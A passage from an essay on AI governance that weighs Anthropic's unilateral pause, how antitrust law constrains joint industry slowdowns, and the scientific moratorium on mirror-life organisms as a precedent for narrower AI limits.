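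Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would spend the six weeks on later stages. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. Evaluators with good access could find out, which is a reason to value the September step more than its modest terms suggest.

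Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind these unilateral steps. Amodei hopes that if a leading company behaves responsibly, its rivals will follow, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for the race towards superintelligence.

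Anthropic's history offers some support to each of them. Other companies copied the idea of a scaling policy. But Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of its safety and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards, and the race began anyway.

### What competition law allows

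Even companies that all want to slow down can't simply agree to do it. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. An agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release nothing new for six months would look very much like such a deal.

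Good intentions may not protect AI companies that agree to pause together from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because it held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In its view, an industry that thinks competition is unsafe should ask Congress to change the law. An AI company that defended a joint pause by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

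Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Altman answered that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Both are right, because the legal danger begins when companies agree with each other to hold back. Any company may decide on its own to admit evaluators or delay a model. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and they have some freedom to develop common safety standards.

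Even a conditional offer carries some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission has treated a public invitation to competitors to raise prices together as unlawful, even though no competitor accepted it. An announcement that a company will stop training if its rivals do has a different purpose but a similar form. Competition law therefore pushes companies towards unilateral promises, which they can change whenever they like.

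The government could remove most of this obstacle fairly quickly. The Justice Department can tell companies beforehand whether it would challenge a particular arrangement. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also make the limits compulsory, so that companies wouldn't need to agree on them. Regulators have good reason to be careful, because the largest companies could use a safety agreement to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Regulators could reduce that danger by approving only specific limits for a fixed period, and by letting outsiders see the terms.

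A treaty between the United States and China to limit their companies would not break any competition law, so the obstacle to one is political.

### Scientists who stopped before they started

Biologists have dealt more successfully with another possible one-shot risk. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and some biologists hoped to eventually build a whole bacterium out of them.

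In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, that no one create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they weren't extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders make clear they wouldn't pay for the work. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the usual molecules, might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defences. Viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it spread in the wild, there might be no way to remove it. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

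Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The scientists widely agreed that nobody should build a living mirror organism, but disagreed about how close researchers should come to building one. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help make long-lasting medicines but would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell. By the end of 2025, the field had a professional norm but no treaty or inspectors.

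Restraint is easier with mirror organisms largely because making one is worth so little. Companies can sell medicines made from mirror molecules without ever making a mirror organism. In the earlier example about choosing a stopping point, suppose the first six levels each bring a gain of 10, later levels bring almost nothing, and everyone agrees that the danger begins somewhere after level 8. Someone who puts the harm from a disaster at 40 and someone who puts it at 1,000 will both want to stop at level 6. Rival AI developers have no such level, because each more capable model has so far been worth more than the last, and nobody can point to a gap between the profitable models and the dangerous ones.

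The scientists also acted early, when they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No company had a product to protect, no country had a lead, and few laboratories had the skills to try to make one. A mirror organism would also make a poor weapon, because it could harm the country that released it as badly as its enemy. Although nobody had ever seen one, scientists could reason about it from what they already knew of immunity and ecology. They have much less knowledge to draw on when they try to predict what an AI system more capable than themselves would do.

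This makes mirror life a poor model for an agreement to halt AI development as a whole, but a better one for narrower limits on things nobody has built. A ban on AI designed to make biological weapons, which Amodei considers the easiest international agreement to reach, has several of the same advantages. Honest companies would lose little under it, and a government could see reasons to sign without knowing who is winning the race.
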